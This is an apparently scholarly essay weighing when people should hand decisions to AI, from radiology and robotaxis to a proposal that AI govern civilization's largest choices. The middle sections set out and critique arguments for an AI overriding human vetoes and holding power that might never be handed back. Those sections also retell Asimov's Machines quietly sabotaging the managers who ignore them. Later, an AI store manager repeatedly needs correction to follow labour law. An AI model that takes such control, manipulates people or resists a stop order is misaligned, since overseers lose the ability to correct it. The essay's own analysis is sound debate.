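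A human driver at a dark traffic light doesn't need permission from a remote office. Human drivers were still caught in the gridlock, which Waymo blames mainly on the size of the power cut. The firefighters and police who moved stalled cars had in effect become Waymo's backup staff. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* records that Waymo and city officials agreed the company had relied too much on these emergency crews.

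Shared software is also easier to improve. Waymo began sending its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, whereas nobody can retrain every driver in San Francisco in a few weeks. Sharing a system therefore makes failures larger, but it can also make them less likely to recur.

### Practical wisdom and independent checks

In *AI and Phronesis* (2022), Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman discuss what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well. People acquire it through practice. Judges and managers will get less practice if AI takes over more sentencing and hiring decisions, and Eisikovits and Feldman fear this may weaken their judgment in other matters too. They also think people value being able to judge for themselves, not only the outcomes.

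Eisikovits and Feldman consider the objection that a man whom a biased judge would have jailed unfairly has little reason to care about the judge's moral development, and that a wise judge might let a fairer algorithm decide. They answer that society should at least discuss whether fairer outcomes are worth losing a basic ability like moral judgment. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give judges a right to keep making unfair decisions.

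A judge could instead reach her own conclusion, compare it with the AI's, try to understand any difference, and usually follow the AI where it was clearly better. This would keep her in practice. However, people in the override experiments were often poor at recognizing when the AI was better, so this approach could lead to deaths that deferring to the AI would prevent.

Someone who defers to an AI could avoid most of the harm to her own judgment by recording her conclusion first and then letting the AI's decision stand. She would still get practice, and she could learn from the cases where they disagreed. But people may not think hard about decisions that change nothing, and Mill thought that people exercise judgment only by choosing.

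How much people learn also depends on whether the AI gives them answers or prompts them to think. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish learning by deference, as when a friend takes your word that it is raining, from learning by inspiration, as when you point to the window and she sees for herself. They argue that an AI that gives moral advice should ask questions and prompt users to think, because people who merely follow its instructions will be no better at moral decisions without it. They also cite research in which professional players of the board game Go improved after seeing how AI systems played, so using AI doesn't always weaken a skill.

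People who still form their own judgments can also notice when the machine goes wrong, as one Lion Air crew did with the 737 MAX. They don't have to be better than the machine. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, a radiologist misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a warning from either leads to further tests, together they miss only 2%, though with more false alarms. Even if she fell out of practice and missed 40%, together they would miss only 4%. But if she merely repeats the AI's answer, they miss 10%, so her independence matters more here than her skill. The real benefit would be smaller, because the same image can mislead both.

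### How much people value deciding

People may also value the right to decide for its own sake. The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants could choose a project themselves or let another participant choose it. Whoever chose also decided how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person before handing over the choice. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive to them.

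The researchers then turned each option into a lottery with the same possible payments and the same odds, but with no decision for anyone to make. They asked participants what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of each lottery. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched giving up control about 17% more, whereas people who cared only about payments and risk should have valued both equally. The participants had therefore been willing to accept a noticeably worse gamble to keep control.

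A consequentialist should count this against taking decisions away from people. But the participants mostly gave up their own money to keep control, whereas a judge who keeps bail decisions because she likes deciding sacrifices other people's liberty. The experiment gives more support to patients who want a say in their own treatment than to professionals who want the final decision on someone else's. It also involved delegating to another person, and people might mind delegating to a machine more or less than that.

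### How likely a failure has to be

Suppose that handing over a decision saves 100 lives in each year. If the system fails after people have lost their skills, the failure costs 2,000 lives. With G for the lives saved each year, L for the lives lost in a failure and p for the chance of a failure in any year, the average yearly result is

G − pL.

Handing over the decisions loses lives on average if the yearly chance of a failure is greater than the number of lives saved each year divided by the number lost in a failure. Here that threshold is 5%, or an average of one failure every 20 years.

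Precautions change both numbers. If doctors work without the AI one day in ten, they lose a tenth of its benefit but keep enough skill to halve the cost of a failure. Reserve staff might halve it again, while using money that could have saved 10 lives a year elsewhere. A health service could also begin by using the AI in only half its hospitals. These figures are all invented:

| Arrangement | Saved each year | Lost in a failure | Break-even chance of failure | Average yearly result at 1% | Average yearly result at 10% |
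|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full handover | 100 | 2,000 | 5% | +80 | −100 |
| Practice without AI | 90 | 1,000 | 9% | +80 | −10 |
| Practice and reserve staff | 80 | 500 | 16% | +75 | +30 |
| Half the hospitals, no help from the rest | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | +40 | −50 |
| Half the hospitals, the rest can help | 50 | 400 | 12.5% | +46 | +10 |

Starting with half the hospitals doesn't change the break-even point by itself, because it halves both the benefit and the loss. It helps only if the other hospitals can take patients during a failure, or if the health service learns something before it expands.

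An arrangement with a higher break-even point isn't always better. Compared with a full handover, reserve staff save lives overall only if the risk is above about 1.3%. A health service that doesn't know the risk might still want them, since they would lead to only 5 more deaths a year if the risk is 1%, but 130 fewer if it is 10%.

A hospital that hands decisions to software probably won't know the yearly risk that the software will fail. Even 20 years without a failure would be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a yearly risk of nearly 14%. Ruling out a risk of 5% would take 59 years without a failure. Adding more hospitals with the same software wouldn't shorten the wait much, because a fault in that software would affect all of them at once.

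The harm from a failure is easier to measure, because a hospital can switch the AI off on purpose and see how its doctors do. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend tracking doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with it off. They see the Polish result as a reason to redesign doctors' work rather than retreat from AI.

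### Backups, vetoes and the patients who pay for them

Every arrangement in the table lets the AI decide on ordinary days wherever the health service has adopted it. Practice and reserve staff protect patients if the AI fails, but they don't require a doctor to overrule it while it is working. A general right for doctors to override it would need a separate justification, because frequent bad overrides would cancel out the benefit that the backup is meant to protect. A hospital would still need someone authorized to stop the whole system when its results look wrong, but that person wouldn't need a veto over each diagnosis.

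The reasons for keeping human skills could also weaken. A second AI, trained by a different company on different data, might check the first independently and more cheaply than a radiologist does. Better designs could make failures rarer or easier to notice, and further trials might confirm that doctors soon recover their skills. People would still value making decisions themselves, but that can't justify many deaths among people who had no part in the decision.

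Having doctors work without the AI to maintain their skills harms some patients. If they do so one day in ten, 10 more people die each year in the example, and a family may later learn that the AI would have caught the tumour. Hospitals already accept a similar risk when trainee surgeons operate, because otherwise there would eventually be no surgeons. Radiologists, though, can practise on stored scans with known diagnoses, which puts nobody at risk. If that maintains their skills, a hospital has no good reason to withhold the AI from real patients.

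A hospital might leave decisions to its doctors, even where a machine does better, so that they keep the skills to take over if the machine fails. A consequentialist should give the future deaths this could prevent the same weight as present ones, allowing for how likely they are, and that requires at least a rough estimate of the danger. Someone could have opposed almost any past improvement in medicine by saying that doctors might come to depend on it. A hospital that gives up 10 lives a year to prepare for a failure should be able to say which failure it has in mind and how many people its doctors could then save.

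## The proposal to hand civilization's largest decisions to AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most of a civilization's high-stakes decisions, such as how to use resources in space and how to treat computer programs that might be conscious. He thinks the AI should also work out what is morally best and act on its conclusions, even where they differ greatly from current practice. This would hand over more than a hospital does when it lets software read its scans, because the hospital still decides what the software is for.

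Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He asks whether to hand these decisions over, not when, and he doesn't think current systems are ready.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The essay opens with a quotation from Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which Machines run the economy of a peaceful world. Some managers secretly ignore the Machines' instructions. The Machines allow for this in their calculations and arrange small failures that make those managers lose their influence. Asimov's robots may not injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. The Machines apply this rule to humanity as a whole, so they will damage a few careers rather than let humanity come to greater harm. One character finds this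 horrible, and another thinks it may be wonderful.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in general form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI far more capable than any person would probably have truer beliefs than people on most topics, so people should defer to it whenever feasible. He called this the principle of epistemic deference and applied it to ethics. He reasoned that most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, since no moral theory has the support of most of them, and that programmers who gave an AI their favourite theory would probably give it a mistaken one. Bostrom considered instead telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, or whatever people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

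Henrik Skaug Sætra defended a more modest arrangement in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He considered objections about legitimacy, participation, accountability, transparency and machines not being moral beings, and concluded that none of them rules out government by AI if people keep controls and backups and set society's basic goals. Sætra's AI would work out how to achieve those goals, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to choose the goals too.

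### Virtue, intelligence and speed

Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons to expect better decisions from AI. The first is that AI could be more virtuous than people. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, but developers can build an AI with moral aims, so he sees no obvious limit to how compassionate or scrupulous it could be. He thinks AI models are already friendlier and more reflective than people. If Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to hold office, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. This is weak evidence of virtue, because a model's answers to questions show little about what it would do with power.

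His second reason is intelligence. Future governments may have to divide resources in space without wasting most of them on competition, or stop small groups from using new technology to threaten whole civilizations. The third is speed, since some of these threats might develop faster than people can respond.

Speed was also a reason to make pilots obey TCAS, but TCAS takes over only in emergencies, and an AI that did the same wouldn't need authority over everything else. Intelligence and speed would be just as useful in Sætra's arrangement, so to justify letting the AI choose the ends, Bentham's Bulldog needs a further argument about how much is at stake in moral questions.

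### How much could depend on getting ethics right

He describes three kinds of future. In an optimal one, those in charge use the world's resources according to the right values. In a compromise future, they follow a reasonable compromise among moral views. In an unguided future, which would resemble the present, nobody aims at either. He guesses that a compromise future would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided future less than 10% of the value of a compromise one. By these estimates, an unguided future would lose more than 99% of the possible value, and he expects this kind of future if people stay in charge. He cites MacAskill's *Better Futures* for the claim that much of the future's expected value lies in outcomes close to the best. The essays in that series discuss ways to improve the future other than avoiding near-term catastrophes.

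Population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different people in them, shows how two reasonable theories could disagree this much. Totalism ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare, w. Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level c, so they add up

w − c

for each person instead. Suppose a civilization could support either 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, or 10 billion with a welfare of 50 each. In billions, totalism gives the larger population a value of 1,000 and the smaller one 500. If the critical level is 5, the larger population is worth −4,000 and the smaller one 450. A civilization that followed the wrong theory could fill space with people whose existence made things worse by the standard of the right one.

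However large the potential gain, the case for handing over control depends on how well people can rule out the worst failures. If an optimal future is worth 100, an unguided one 1 and a failed handover 0, then handing over control has the higher expected value as long as it has more than a 1% chance of producing the optimal future. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend gambling on such odds. A failed handover could also be much worse than nothing, for example if the AI created vast numbers of suffering minds. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the chance of success would have to be above 50.5%.

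### Why he thinks advice would not be enough

People could keep control and ask the AI for moral advice. Bentham's Bulldog supports this as a temporary stage, but he expects people to reject the advice that matters most. Nearly every past society tolerated serious wrongs such as slavery or torture, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. He suggests that neglecting the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about, may be a present wrong. He notes that people who conclude they should stop eating meat or give away most of their money rarely do so. The mistakes that remain after people take advice will tend to be the ones they least want to correct.

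He also compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. This is the track-record argument Lange rejected, applied to a whole civilization. The comparison works for chess because the beginner and Carlsen both want to win, and the result shows who was right. But a person who vetoes an AI's plan for society may understand the plan and want a different outcome.

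### The six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only after an AI met these conditions:

- **Alignment:** There is strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims, either from good behaviour when it could have misbehaved or from studying its internal workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** It wants to find moral truths and changes its mind in response to evidence. Surveys of professional philosophers could test whether it is better at philosophy than the best people.
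- **No lock-in:** It remains willing to revise its values and doesn't try to make its current ones permanent.
- **Coherence:** Its preferences stay fairly stable unless it has a good reason to change them.
- **Intelligence:** It is capable enough for the decisions it makes, and vastly more capable than people before it makes most of them.
- **Testing:** It has made good decisions where less was at stake, perhaps by running a company, and has then advised people on larger ones.

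Philosophical aptitude is hard to test because nobody has a list of correct answers to ethical questions to check against. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

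In one of his plans, human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve them. The improved AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This requires each generation to recognize philosophy that is better than its own. If each had a 90% chance of choosing a successor that was better, the chance of ten correct choices in a row would be about 35%. According to Forethought's notes on a podcast interview with him, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, also doubted that AIs could evaluate themselves as well as the plan requires.

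The researcher Carl Shulman suggested a second plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason by different rules and see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics or forecasting. People would then trust the best performers on moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might fail, because an AI that reasons well could still reach the wrong moral view if it started from the wrong intuitions.

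Even if no AI can solve ethics, he thinks that one wiser than the best human philosophers would still make more sensible decisions than people do. But he concedes that most of the future's possible value would probably be lost in that case too. This fallback argument therefore has to rest mainly on avoiding terrible mistakes rather than on the prospect of a near-perfect future.

### Whether people would lose their say

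The obvious objection is that people would no longer govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule could exclude far more beings. If computer programs can be conscious, these digital minds may come to outnumber people, and he cites a rough estimate from Bostrom of a quadrillion for every human. One way to hand over power would be to give them the vote. On Bostrom's figure, a handover that helped only one digital mind in a million would help a billion of them for each person who lost a say.

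If digital minds are conscious, this is a good argument against letting only humans vote. It doesn't show that the wisest AI should rule, because a digital mind with a vote might be as selfish or ignorant as any other voter. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay similarly objected that granting political rights to digital minds doesn't settle who would hold power or how.

He also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. Bostrom had considered a similar arrangement that set aside the Milky Way for human needs. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they might accept the deal, but it would protect them only if the AI honored it once nobody could enforce it.

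His third reply is that democracy may be valuable only because of its results. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop, and most voters know little about what they are voting on. But patients and scientists agree that the treatment should cure cancer, whereas voters disagree about aims as well as means. Even an expert who predicts perfectly can't consent on someone else's behalf, as Holm's example of Hannah shows.

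Another commenter pointed out that most people already have almost no political power yet still run their own lives, and that they might be freer under a benevolent AI than they are now. That is possible, but voters can remove a bad government, and people might have no way to remove an AI that governed badly.

### Conclusions that people would find alien

A wiser AI might also reach moral conclusions that people would hate. It might accept what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everyone has a wonderful life. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people's values will change beyond recognition over long periods anyway, unless somebody fixes them, and that fixing today's values would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on everyone who came later.

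He adds that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to put it down, even though she wants the drink. One reader asked an AI to criticize the essay, and it raised a good objection to this analogy. Learning about the poison doesn't change the woman's aim of staying alive, but moral reflection might change her ultimate aims. If there are no moral truths, it is unclear why she should care now about what she would want after such a change.

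If ethics has no correct answers, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to act as a parliament of the views that people would reach on reflection. In his example, 50% of the seats go to totalists, 20% to critical-level theorists and 30% to people with a person-affecting view, on which it is not in itself good to create additional happy people. The outcome would also depend on the parliament's decision rule. Under majority rule, the totalists would need only one more vote to get everything they wanted, whereas under proportional division each group would control its own share of resources. The AI would have no obviously neutral way to choose between these rules.

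Another reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would endorse a morality that conflicts with them. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that his alignment condition rules out hidden motives but doesn't require agreement with people. But this makes the condition harder to check, because if an AI recommended something most people found appalling, they would have trouble telling whether it had discovered a moral truth or had bad values. Developers would be tempted to train such answers away, and the podcast notes mention the risk of locking in something mediocre by selecting against "weird" conclusions.

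### Who would control the AI

Governments or companies might try to build the ruling AI to serve themselves. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project with many participants, or laws that require influential AIs to be virtuous. Governments could also act on a plan only if AIs from rival companies all agreed to it, while outside investigators watched for collusion.

The best criticism in the comments came from a reader who argued that, after a handover, whoever can rewrite an AI's mind can take over every institution it runs. If digital minds could vote, their owners could also create as many supporters as they needed. In a country with 200 million human voters, a company running 201 million obedient copies of a program would have a majority.

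Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs controlled by a corporation or state presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't qualify. He added that if they were virtuous, it wouldn't matter who had made them. The reader replied that an owner could build a virtuous AI to win people's trust, wait for the handover and then change it. All six conditions concern the AI, and none limits who can change it later.

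A seventh condition could forbid anyone to alter the AI after the handover. This would conflict with another safeguard he proposes, a legal process for taking back control if the handover happens early. If that process worked, a group that took control of it could also take control of the AI. Constitutions deal with a similar problem by requiring many separate bodies to agree to an amendment, and the same approach might work here. People would then permanently keep one very large decision, whether the AI stays in charge.

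### Whether refusing to defer would be negligent

Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out the case for deferring to AI before rejecting it. According to that case, people neglect the scale of problems, have confused moral intuitions, fail to coordinate and often fail to satisfy even their own preferences. If an AI could overcome these weaknesses, someone who insisted on using her own judgment would look like a doctor who ignores an accurate test.

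The essay's main answer, which is close to Mill's, is that a person whose choices were all made for them would miss part of a good life even if every choice were right. This is persuasive for careers and friendships, but less so for decisions about how to use distant galaxies. Hardly anyone expects to make those decisions, and an AI could make them while leaving people's private lives alone.

The institute also finds a contradiction in the case for deference. If people have almost no idea what the best futures look like, as advocates say, they can't be confident that an AI should maximize expected value. Bentham's Bulldog avoids part of this problem by letting the AI work out its own moral principles. But he still compares expected benefits when he argues that the stakes outweigh people's loss of political power.

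A second essay from the Cosmos Institute raises an objection that applies more directly to government. Adam Smith criticized the "man of system", who arranges people like chess pieces and forgets that they have wills of their own. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that if people do best with little direction from above, a wise AI would know this and leave them alone. But their freedom would last only as long as the AI thought it useful.

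The charge of negligence also holds only if a better decision-maker is available. A radiologist can be negligent for ignoring a system that a trial has shown to work. No AI has met the six conditions, so nobody is negligent today for refusing to let one govern. At most, people might have a duty to find out whether such an AI is possible.

### Which steps depend on contested moral theories

When the argument covers a single kind of decision, everyone can agree beforehand on what counts as a bad result, such as a missed tumour, and then compare the AI with people. Under this proposal, the AI would also decide what counts as a good result, so there is no agreed measure by which to call it better. The losses in premise 2 are also different. Singer's principle is a duty to prevent bad things from happening, but much of the value Bentham's Bulldog hopes to gain consists of happy lives that would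 otherwise never begin.

| Step in the argument | Does it need consequentialism? | Does it need correct answers in ethics? |
|---|---|---|
| AI would make fewer factual mistakes and decide faster | No | No |
| AI would be less likely to allow mass cruelty | No | Only agreement that cruelty is wrong |
| Most possible value lies in near-best futures | Not strictly, but it needs a way to add up value across lives | Yes, or a reader's own values in their place |
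| The stakes outweigh people's loss of political power | Largely | No, but it needs a way to compare the two |
| People should accept surprising moral conclusions | No | Yes |
| Without moral truths, AI should find a compromise | No | No, but it needs a fair way to weigh views |

The step about cruelty has the widest appeal. As Bentham's Bulldog says, nobody has to be a consequentialist to fear a future that neglects galaxies full of conscious beings. A contractualist who compares objections one at a time could agree, because a digital mind in constant pain has a stronger complaint than a person who can no longer vote. But a happy mind that nobody creates has no complaint, so this contractualist could support strong legal protection for digital minds and still reject the handover, unless people proved unable to provide that protection themselves.

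### AI in government office

Governments have so far given AI much less authority than this. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet from January 2026, but only as an adviser. The best-known case is Diella, a chatbot that had helped Albanians use government services online. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister and said it would manage and award all public contracts to prevent corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*.

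Rama later said his government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026). A year after the appointment, Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency said that the project was in development and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions.

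By mid-November 2026, the government was presenting a new procurement system in which Diella would help at every stage, from drafting specifications to evaluating bids. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an account of the presentation by the government's Media and Information Agency, Rama says that work on the system is about to start and that people will still make the decisions.

Albania's experience also partly supports the reader who worried about who controls an AI. Prosecutors accuse officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and the agency's director has been under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella for wrongdoing. But if Diella had been awarding contracts as Rama first promised, the officials accused of rigging tenders would have been running the software that chose the winners.

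## Why success at bounded tasks may not carry over to governing

No AI has yet governed a country, so anyone who expects one to do it well must infer this from how AI does at other tasks. Driving and reading scans are bounded tasks, so people can score the results. Developers used such scores to train the systems, and researchers then used the scores to show that the systems did better than people. An AI is harder to improve and test when nobody can score its results.

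AI has overtaken people at chess, at some kinds of diagnosis and at driving on certain streets, but this is limited evidence that it would govern better than they do. People mostly build and test AI where they can measure success, so its victories come largely from those fields, and success at governing is harder to measure. The victories are still some evidence, because language models do well at many tasks that nobody specifically trained them for.

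### Few trials and slow results

Waymo's system has driven millions of miles on similar streets, but a government decides whether to go to war or rebuild its pension system only a few times in a generation, in different circumstances each time. Suppose officials choose rightly half the time and an AI would do so 60% of the time. A trial would need about 390 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level. A country that faced four such decisions a year, and gave half of them to the AI, would need 195 years to collect that many. Someone would also have to know which choices were right, and a pension reform may take decades to succeed or fail.

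The best reply is to pool results from many places. If 100 cities each made one comparable decision a year, and half of them let the AI decide, the trial would take about eight years. This could produce good evidence about bus routes or building permits, but not about decisions that cities don't make, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. A defender would also need evidence that the AIs that do best on small public decisions also do best on large ones.

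A government could get more cases by testing an AI on past policy decisions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that some forecasting companies rerun their systems on old questions, using only the information available at the time. But the government would know only what followed from the choice people made, not what would have followed from the AI's choice. Researchers studying bail had the same difficulty because they could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them.

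### Aims that people dispute

Everyone agrees that missing a tumour is bad, but people can disagree about which health budget is better. Suppose one would prevent 1,000 deaths among people over 80 and another would prevent 600 deaths among children. An AI could forecast both numbers perfectly and still be unable to determine which budget was better. Courts face a similar choice when two measures of fairness conflict.

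A defender can reply that voters could choose the aims and leave the means to the AI, as Sætra proposed, and that people already share many aims, such as preventing famine. If an AI did better than the government on every measure that rival parties cared about, it would have a strong claim to decide. To test this, the parties would have to name their measures before the trial. Even an AI with an 80% chance of beating the government on each of ten independent measures would have only an 11% chance of winning on all ten. If it won on eight and lost on two, the parties would have to argue about which measures mattered most. In any case, this reply supports letting AI choose only the means.

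### People who react to policy

Taxpayers and companies change their behaviour when a government changes its rules, whereas a tumour doesn't change shape when a hospital buys new software. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In the 2000s, for example, English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some patients had to wait outside in ambulances until the hospital was ready to start counting the four hours.

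In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic models. A model that fits people's behaviour under one policy may fail under another, because people form new expectations and act on them. Suppose 1,000 tax returns share an odd feature, 400 of them are fraudulent, and an AI has every return with that feature audited. If 300 of the cheats learn to avoid the feature, only 100 of the remaining 700 returns are fraudulent the next year. The share of audits that find fraud falls from 40% to about 14%, although nothing is wrong with the software.

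An AI could adapt faster than a legislature, perhaps revising a rule within days of people finding a way around it. It might also foresee how people would react to a new rule. To establish that it can, researchers would have to record its predictions about untried policies, then check them after governments introduced those policies in some places but not others.

The closest evidence comes from forecasting, where AI has improved quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026, AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with questions about events over the next four months.

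How AI compares with the best people is still in dispute. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that it is comparing improving machines with old human results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable over time and plans to collect new predictions. The people in the Metaculus Cup also may not have been the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such wins as "more like exhibition results".

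A government also needs to predict the effects of its decisions. A finance minister has to know how a tax cut would change unemployment, which is a different question from whether unemployment will rise by December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

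Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government. If voters elect the opposition because the economy is already failing, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without causing one. Researchers at the institute are studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Good results there would be encouraging, though real societies are harder to predict than a game. Forecasts decades ahead are even harder to test, because no one can check them until the outcome is known.

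### Knowledge that official records leave out

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it is what people know about their own circumstances, and it may be out of date before it reaches the planner. Prices let people respond to what others know without anyone having to collect that knowledge.

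Even detailed records can leave out much of what is needed to predict people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that 160 teams entered in 2017. The teams had 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model with only four variables did almost as well.

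Newer results are mostly similar. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, only 0.01 better than a model with a single variable. Their models predicted some outcomes much better, such as household income, with a score of 0.53. So far they have used only half the families and standard methods like those in the competition, so the newest kinds of AI might do better.

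A Dutch competition did include newer methods. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The organizers scored predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the future parents without too many false alarms. The best model using government records on about six million people scored 0.59, and a language model adapted to the task scored 0.57. The best model using a survey of only 1,382 people scored 0.76.

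Part of that gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model was also more accurate when the researchers tested both models on the same people. The survey asked people whether they intended to have children, which the government's records didn't show. A model that used only those intentions scored 0.64. This fits Hayek's argument well, since people knew something important that the government's records lacked.

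For some questions, ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, after correcting for the number of forecasters. The superforecasters hadn't beaten it either.

An AI government wouldn't have to rely on old records, though. It could use market prices, and it could question millions of citizens at once, which no planner in Hayek's day could do. But people may not answer honestly when the answer affects what they get. A farmer will exaggerate how much water he needs if the AI distributes water according to need. This reply would need support from experiments in which the AI distributed things better than a market or a local council did, even when people could gain by misleading it.

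Governments also don't need to predict every life. An insurer can't tell which customers will die next year but can forecast roughly how many will, and an AI might correctly predict that a rent subsidy would reduce evictions without being able to tell whose. Accuracy may also improve. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) concludes that many such outcomes will remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets, but *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that better research keeps removing errors that once looked irreducible. In the Dutch case, Sivak and colleagues estimate that chance in conception and pregnancy would limit a survey-based model to between 0.86 and 0.94, which leaves room for improvement.

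These studies suggest that where people and AI both predict badly, the difference in their error rates, h − a, may be small. Refusing the AI would then do less harm than it does in breast screening or driving. The studies don't suggest that officials predict people's lives better than AI.

### Nobody outside to correct the system

The safety records of robotaxis and cockpit computers partly reflect outside control. California could suspend Cruise's robotaxi permits, and aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX. If an AI ran the courts, the police and the regulators, there might be nobody outside it with the power to intervene, so a good record under supervision would be weak evidence of how it would behave without supervision.

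A shop in San Francisco shows how much an AI manager can still depend on supervision. The start-up Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After about five months, just over $60,000 was left, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports. The shop had taken in around $20,000, roughly what the AI had cost to run. Luna set a price of $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

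Five months' rent would come to $37,500, so a human manager might also have lost money there, and nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. The legal problems are more worrying than the losses. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the rules it had written.

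A defender can reply that human governments have no higher authority either. Courts, voters and rival politicians correct them from within, and separate AIs could correct one another in the same way. For this to work, the AIs would have to make different mistakes and report each other's. Developers could test that by planting errors in one system and seeing whether the others caught them. They would also need evidence that an AI obeys an order to stop even when it calculates that the order is a mistake, since that is when obedience matters most.

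### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A society that has handed its army and courts to AI may be unable to take them back, whereas a hospital that regrets adopting an AI can return to having two radiologists read every scan. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule carries this danger too, because people have sometimes kept harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't see why starting with people in power and perhaps passing control to AI later should be safer than the reverse.

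One reason is that people who keep power can still hand it over next year, whereas an AI might never hand it back. Suppose a handover has a 70% chance of turning out well, worth +100, and a 30% chance of turning out badly, worth −200. Handing over now has an expected value of +10. If waiting ten years would reveal which it was going to be, at a cost of 20, people could go ahead only in the good case. The expected value of waiting is then

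0.7 × 100 − 20 = +50.

But people might ruin the future themselves during those ten years. If that outcome is also worth −200, waiting is better only if the chance of it is below about 15%. So anyone defending an early handover needs evidence that human rule is at least that dangerous, or that people would learn very little by waiting. The case for waiting would be much weaker if people could reliably reverse the handover.

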